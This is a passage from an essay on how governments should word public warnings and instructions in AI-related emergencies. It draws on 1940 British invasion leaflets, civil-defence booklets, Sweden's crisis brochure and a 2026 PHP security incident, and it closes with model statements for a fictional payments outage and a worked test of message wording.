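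| Narayan, September 2026 | Specific about past incidents, vague about the future | Not given | Cyber defence and incident response | None | Partial |
| Prime Minister's Office, November 2026 | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Not given, but the published letter admits uncertainty | Cyber defence, testing and diplomacy | None | Partial |
| Trump, September to November 2026 | Losing to China; denies concern about extinction | Not given | Voluntary testing, promotion of AI | To say "super intelligence" | Mostly good |

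Trump's policy is more consistent with his words than Burnham's is, since he denies the danger and does little about it. The exception is the June 2026 testing order, which makes little sense if there is no danger to find. But consistency alone doesn't make a statement good, because a government that wrongly denied a danger and ignored it would be consistent and still leave its people unprotected.

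Burnham's warning is the best overall, mainly because he published the advice behind it. A sceptic can read the institute's letter and dispute it, but an appeal to a "High IQ" president gives a sceptic nothing to check. Narayan's statement is the better model for describing an incident, because he included facts that made the danger look smaller as well as facts that embarrassed the government. Sunak explained the disagreement among experts more clearly than Burnham or Narayan did.

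None of these speakers asked the public to do anything useful, and they were probably right not to. But people who hear that the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point will want to know whether they should act, and Burnham could have told them they did not need to. He could also have said whether the government has the legal power to stop a company from building the kind of AI he described. The Commons committee had listed that power among the gaps twelve days earlier, so an honest answer would have included a deadline for ministers to decide whether to ask Parliament for it.

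## Instructions for an emergency, with a worked statement

A government that warns of a danger years away can honestly tell most people that they don't need to do anything yet. In an emergency, people have to make decisions within minutes, such as whether to leave home or stop using a bank card. British officials had to write instructions for such decisions in June 1940, when they thought a German invasion might be weeks away.

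### "Stay put"

Refugees had crowded the roads of Belgium and France that spring and got in the way of the Allied armies. To prevent the same thing in Britain, the government sent a leaflet called *If the Invader Comes* to all 15 million households from 18 June. Its first rule, in the text reproduced by History Learning Site, was to remain in place if the Germans landed: "The order is 'stay put'."

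*Invasion Publicity during the Second World War* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog, shows that the departments behind the leaflet had different aims: the Ministry of Home Security wanted to stop people fleeing needlessly, the army wanted some areas clear of civilians, and the Ministry of Information wanted to rouse people to resist. The War Cabinet replaced an instruction to harass the enemy with advice to think before acting and to put one's country first.

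The compromise left people unsure what to do. The leaflet told drivers to make their cars useless to the enemy but didn't explain how. Its sixth rule asked managers and workmen to organise "some system" for resisting a sudden attack, and Hansard (1940) records an MP asking the government what that meant. The leaflet also assured readers that German parachutists would not feel at all brave. The Spectator wondered how this would help a housewife with a knitting needle who found one at her door with a sub-machine gun.

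"Stay put" was easy to remember, but the slogan left out an exception. The text under the rule explained that the commander-in-chief might order some places to evacuate. Officials knew before publication that people might misunderstand the phrase, and by 23 July the Ministry of Information was listing confusion over it among the reasons the government's standing had fallen.

A government poll found that about 60% of people had read the leaflet, while 20% had not bothered to read it because they thought the threat of invasion was a joke. Mass Observation reported that the leaflet treated people as "blithering idiots", though the MOI's regional offices mostly heard that it was clear and welcome.

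A second leaflet, *Stay Where You Are*, followed at the end of July. Harold Nicolson of the MOI, who had written one of the drafts, thought it absurd to expect people to stay at home without telling them what to do. The government printed 15 million copies for £13,433, so money was not the obstacle to a better leaflet. Critics called the instructions too indefinite to be of much value. Drivers learned how to disable a car only in the spring of 1941, when a third leaflet, *Beating the Invader*, told them to remove the distributor head and leads and empty the tank.

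The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether any of the leaflets would have kept people off the roads. The complaints are better evidence about the wording. An instruction needs its exception stated beside it, and people need to know who can cancel the instruction.

The first leaflet told people to make sure an order was genuine before they obeyed it, and to ask a policeman or air raid warden they knew by sight. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so people in an AI emergency would need a similar way to check.

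### The siren dispute

That summer people also argued about when the air raid sirens should sound. Sounding them for every lone aircraft interrupted work and sleep, but without a warning people might not reach a shelter in time. On 2 July, according to MOI Digital, people in Grimsby welcomed fewer alarms, while people in Boston, also in Lincolnshire, were worried by the lack of sirens. An official in Nottingham denied that the policy had changed, and people met the denial with "scepticism and derision".

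Explaining the siren policy seems to have helped in some places. By 23 July people around Newcastle appeared to understand the reasons for it better, but night workers in Leicester feared that their wives and children would not have time to take shelter. Two weeks later, the ministry heard from several regions that people were not taking cover during daylight raids. It found some evidence that taking cover was "ceasing to have the sanction of public opinion", as MOI Digital shows. The siren policy may not have been the cause, because people were also getting used to raids that did them no harm.

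The British government can now send a loud alert to most mobile phones in the country or in a single area. People would learn to ignore these alerts if it sent one for every computer failure, but if it sent them rarely, some people would assume that no alert meant no danger. It should therefore tell the public in advance what would trigger an alert, and that there may be danger even without one.

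### Why 49% was a failure

Mass Observation found that 49% of the people it interviewed said they had read *Beating the Invader*. A manufacturer would be very pleased to reach half the market with one advertisement. In its 1941 paper on home propaganda, the Ministry of Information calculated that if the figure held for the whole country, nearly 20 million people had read the leaflet, of which the government had issued about 15 million copies.

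But everybody needed the instructions, so what mattered was that about 20 million people had not read them. Even if half the drivers in a town had stayed at home, the other half would still have blocked the roads for the army.

Even 49% was probably too high. A third of the study's interviews took place in Kentish villages, where people had more reason than most to read about invasion. Some people may also have said they had read the leaflet when they had only glanced at it.

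The government had tried to attract readers. Duff Cooper asked Churchill to write an introduction because it would "induce many people to read and to keep it", according to the International Churchill Society (2018). Announcements in Parliament reached fewer people still. Sir John Anderson told MPs in the spring of 1942 what civilians should do in an invasion, and the north-east's regional officer reported that the speech went "almost unnoticed", according to the Ministry of Information's *Public Reaction to the Government's Announcement of Invasion Measures* (1942). A minister who uses Parliament to announce emergency instructions about AI should not assume that the public has heard them.

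### Civil-defence booklets since the war

In the 1970s the British government prepared *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to live through a nuclear attack, and planned to distribute it only if war seemed close. After newspapers took an interest, the government put it on sale in May 1980 for 50p. The booklet told households to whitewash their windows, build a refuge by leaning doors against an inside wall, and store food and water for fourteen days.

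Many readers found the instructions absurdly small beside the danger. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, which helped to revive the campaign against nuclear weapons. In Raymond Briggs's book *When the Wind Blows* (1982), a retired couple follow the official advice and die of radiation sickness. The advice had some value, since a refuge could have protected people from radioactive dust if they were far from an explosion. But the booklet came out in peacetime, when readers could still ask why the government was not preventing the war.

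A booklet on surviving the loss of human control over AI would deserve the same reception, because no household precaution would be enough to protect people. Advice on managing without card payments or mains water for a few days is much more believable, and it works whether the cause is an AI agent, a foreign state or a storm.

Britain took this general approach in 2004, when the Home Office sent out a leaflet advising people to "Go in, stay in, tune in". *Citizens at war* (Rhodes, 2015) reports that the psychiatric historian Edgar Jones contrasted this advice with the Second World War, when the government encouraged civilians to carry on as normal. The invasion leaflets were an exception, as they told people to "stay put". The 2004 slogan is an improvement because people who "tune in" know where to find their next instruction.

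Sweden also prepares people for many emergencies at once. In November 2024 the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency began sending *In case of crisis or war*, its fifth such brochure since the Second World War, to 5.2 million households over two weeks. About 55,000 people had downloaded it before the mailing began, according to the agency's announcement, which the Swedish Chamber of Commerce reposted as *The brochure "In case of crisis or war"* (2024). That is about one download for every 95 households, so publishing it only online would probably have missed nearly everyone. The brochure is also available in simplified Swedish, sign language, audio and braille, according to the opening page of *In case of crisis or war* (2024).

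Delivering the brochure to every home does not show how many people read it or stored any water. Örebro University's *Household preparedness campaigns during times of uncertainty engage*, a summary of research based on a national survey, reports that many Swedes take an interest in preparedness and follow the state's recommendations. Their engagement varies with their social background, interest in politics and confidence in the authorities. People who distrust the government may therefore be the least prepared, and officials would need to reach them through someone else, such as an employer or a local charity. In January 2026 Sweden began sending a separate brochure to 130,000 workplaces.

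### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The closest recent case linked to AI involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers found bugs in PHP but thought nobody could exploit them, so its maintainers left them unfixed. Earlier this year another team used AI to help turn the bugs into a way to take over servers (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). The researchers and the PHP Foundation then spent months privately preparing the largest hosting companies for a public fix on 21 October.

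Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October. By the time the fix came out, people were writing online that the attack method had leaked, according to posts collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave instructions before the fix was available. *Critical security issue affecting PHP* told organisations to expect the fix by 3 pm on 21 October, to find every system that used PHP, and to watch the ones connected to the internet for attacks. If they could not repair a system immediately, they should consider taking it offline. The NCSC also promised to update the page. An administrator could follow all of these instructions, but a factory manager could not do the same with the sixth rule of 1940.

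By 22 October, 32 British government services were offline and four were partly unavailable. The minister for cyber security, Liz Lloyd, told the House of Lords that most of the disruption was precautionary, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance mode, and Finland took public services offline.

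Ordinary users had nothing to repair, but they needed to know why websites had disappeared. The security company Malwarebytes told them that a site might be in maintenance mode as a precaution. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) also told readers to expect error pages. Without these explanations, people could easily have mistaken the precautions for the attack.

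Reports of attacks were confusing because "exploitation" could mean an attempt or a successful break-in. Amazon's cloud business described the flaws as widely exploited, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation by the afternoon of 26 October. Researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, and attackers had taken control of a decoy server that a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable. An official who reported 50,000 "attacks" that day would have badly misled the public, even though the number was technically correct.

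The danger continued, and on 4 November the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new version of the attack that "ravages servers". By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

Switching off a website for a few hours to repair it is not hysteria. It is harder to establish whether the warnings prevented a disaster. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of break-ins, credits the private preparations but also luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Both probably mattered. The case shows only that specialists will follow clear instructions about their own systems, and households may not respond as well.

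### Plans and exercises for an AI emergency

Published plans for AI emergencies concentrate on how institutions would deal with one another. CISA, the American cyber security agency, has held two exercises on AI incidents, aimed at sharing information between government and industry, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that Australia needs a plan that brings AI companies, experts and data centre operators together with the government, and that without one it would fall back on arrangements for cyber attacks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could build on the emergency management system it has developed since the early 2000s.

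A participant in a crisis simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events they had rehearsed. He doubted that anyone could write one to cover every possible threat. His doubt is fair for a detailed plan, but officials can draft instructions for an emergency's effects without predicting its cause.

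One exercise did deal with the public. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a January 2025 exercise in Virginia, where officials and emergency workers discussed how AI might undermine trust in the emergency services.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives were preparing for a public revolt after a major AI incident. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), they mainly have in mind a cyber attack that knocks out something like banking or the internet. If a government has not rehearsed, the company involved may have a polished statement ready before the minister does.

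Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis because decision-makers will have little time to negotiate during one. Governments should also draft public instructions in advance, since they will have little time to write them then.

### One event, three statements

Suppose card payments fail across Britain at 9.10 on a Tuesday morning. Investigators later find that AI agents broke into Larkfield, a fictional payments company. The government speaks within the hour, again that evening, and on Wednesday after discovering it has made a mistake.

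On Tuesday morning nobody could be sure that AI was involved. A power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted Lloyds, HSBC and Revolut on 20 October 2026 (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). A minister who blamed AI agents for a failure like that would have trouble persuading people the next time.

Each statement runs down the left-hand column, with the evidence for each sentence on the right.

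**First hour: Tuesday, 9.50 am**

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Card payments and some banking apps stopped working across Britain at about 9.10 this morning. | In June 1940 a midnight bulletin that a raid had begun made people nervous, MOI Digital shows. This sentence says what has failed, and instructions follow quickly. |
| Engineers do not know the cause yet. | The October power failure shows why guessing is risky. |
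| If a payment fails, do not try it again until the government says you can. | "Stay put" did not tell people when to stop obeying it. |
| A second attempt could take the money twice. | Home Intelligence expected trouble from orders without reasons. |
| If you have to pay for something now, use cash or ask the seller to wait. | Warnings work better when people can do something about the threat. |
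| Cash machines are working, and banks have extra notes. | Northern Rock's customers queued until they had a reason to stop. The Bank of England must have supplied the notes first. |
| Pharmacies will give you prescribed medicine today even if you cannot pay. | Householders lost heart in 1941 when dustcarts had no room for their salvage, so pharmacies must have agreed to this beforehand. |
| Nobody from your bank, the police or the government will ask you to move your money. | The 1940 leaflet warned people about faked orders. |
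| If someone does, end the call and ring the number on your card. | This replaces the policeman whom people knew by sight. |
| The next update is at 11 am on BBC radio and the government's website, even if there is no news. | In 1940 the leaflet promised more detail only "when the danger comes nearer". The NCSC gave a time. |

**First day: Tuesday, 6 pm**

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Larkfield, a company that processes card payments. | Vague bulletins in 1940 led people to imagine something worse. |
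| Larkfield shut down its systems at 9.10 am to stop them. | In October, users needed to know that missing websites were often a precaution. |
| About half of card payments are working again, and the rest will take at least two days. | Claims that Birmingham was almost normal after a raid damaged trust in official news. |
| Investigators do not know who was running the agents, or whether anyone was. | Admitting uncertainty about facts usually costs little trust. |
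| Larkfield's records show that failed payments did not leave customers' accounts, but the banks are still checking. | A company knows most about its own incident but has reasons to play it down, so the sentence names the source. |
| If a payment fails, do not try it again until the government says you can. | Home Intelligence recommended repetition, and new wording might suggest a new instruction. |
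| Banks and energy companies will not charge you for payments that are late because of the failure. | People judge a warning partly by what the government does about it. |
| After reports that the agents had reached hospitals, the NHS checked its computers and found no sign of them. | In September 1940 northerners asked for a denial or explanation of rumours that an invasion had failed, according to the Ministry of Information. |
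| The next update is at 8 am tomorrow. | Updates at fixed times give rumours less time to spread. This is a judgement, since nobody tested it in 1940. |

**After a correction: Wednesday, 2 pm**

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Yesterday the government reported that failed payments had not left customers' accounts. | The security firm Unit 42 withdrew a specific claim about a PHP attack two days after making it, as SC Media UK reported. Readers knew what to disregard. |
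| That was wrong. | In 1940 people noticed that the government confirmed the loss of the *Lancastria* only after an American newspaper had reported it. |
| The banks have found that between 30,000 and 50,000 of those payments did leave accounts, some of them twice. | A range tells people more than "several" did in 1940. |
| The government relied on Larkfield's records, which were incomplete. | Listeners forgave the BBC's mistakes when they thought them honest. |
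| Please check your account for payments made yesterday. | A single action is easier to ask for than a new habit. |
| If money is missing, your bank will return it by Friday without your having to ask. | After the Tokyo attack, people who needed no treatment took up doctors' time. This should reduce needless calls. |
| If you cannot buy food or medicine before then, ring the number on your card. | Home Intelligence wanted arrangements for hard cases. |
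| You can now try failed payments again, but first check that the original did not go through. | "Stay put" needed a second leaflet to clarify it. This ends the old instruction openly. |
| Investigators still do not know who was running the agents. | Saying nothing might suggest that the government had found out and was hiding it. |
| The next update is at 6 pm. | A correction makes people more likely to want another update. |

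The sentence about Larkfield's records was the riskiest, but it belonged in Tuesday's statement because customers would have asked at once whether they had lost money, and newspapers would have quoted Larkfield anyway. Saying that the banks were still checking was a better safeguard than leaving the sentence out, because caution can limit the damage from a later correction, as it did in the British vaccine experiment.

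Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of emergency, so it supports the choices but doesn't prove that these statements would work. The government can at least test beforehand whether people understand them.

### Testing the key instruction

Nobody can run a proper test in the first hour, so officials should test the instruction months earlier. Suppose they are choosing between two versions:

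- A: "If a payment fails, please wait before trying again."
- B: "If a payment fails, do not try it again until the government says you can."

They recruit 2,000 adults from across the country and assign 1,000 at random to each version. Interviewers then describe a situation: "A shop refuses your card at noon. At one o'clock you have heard nothing new. What do you do?" Anyone who would try the card again has not understood the message. Interviewers don't ask whether the message was clear, because people tend to say yes.

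Suppose 74% understand version A and 80% understand version B. The difference is 6 percentage points, but some of it could be due to who happened to see which version. A 95% confidence interval shows how much:

1. Multiply the share who understood by the share who did not, then divide by the number of people. For A this is 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000192. For B it is 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000160.
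2. Add the results and take the square root. This gives a standard error of 0.0188, or about 1.9 points.
3. Multiply by 1.96, which gives a margin of about 3.7 points.
4. Subtract the margin from 6 and add it to 6. The interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points.

The whole interval is above zero, so version B is very probably better and the government should use it. If all of Britain's roughly 55 million adults saw the message, a gain of 2.3 to 9.7 points would mean that 1.3 million to 5.3 million more of them understood it. If the scores had been 78% and 80%, the interval would have included zero, and officials could not have claimed to know that version B was better. They could still have chosen it, since both versions cost the same to send.

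Version B is still not good enough. One person in five misunderstood it, which nationally would be about 11 million adults. Everyone in the test also saw the message, but a real alert would miss some people. If it reached 70% of adults and 80% of them understood it, only 56% would know what to do. That is not far above the 49% who said they had read *Beating the Invader*.

An average can hide poor results in one group. If each version went to only 100 people over 75, the margin of error for that group would be about 12 points, too wide to detect a difference of 6. Officials worried about older people or people who speak little English need to recruit extra participants from those groups.

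The 200 people who misunderstood version B can help most with the next draft, so interviewers should ask them what they thought the sentence meant. Some may have assumed that using a different card did not count as trying again. Others may not have known how the government would tell them it was safe. Officials can then rewrite the sentence and test it on another 1,000 people, as long as the payments are still working.
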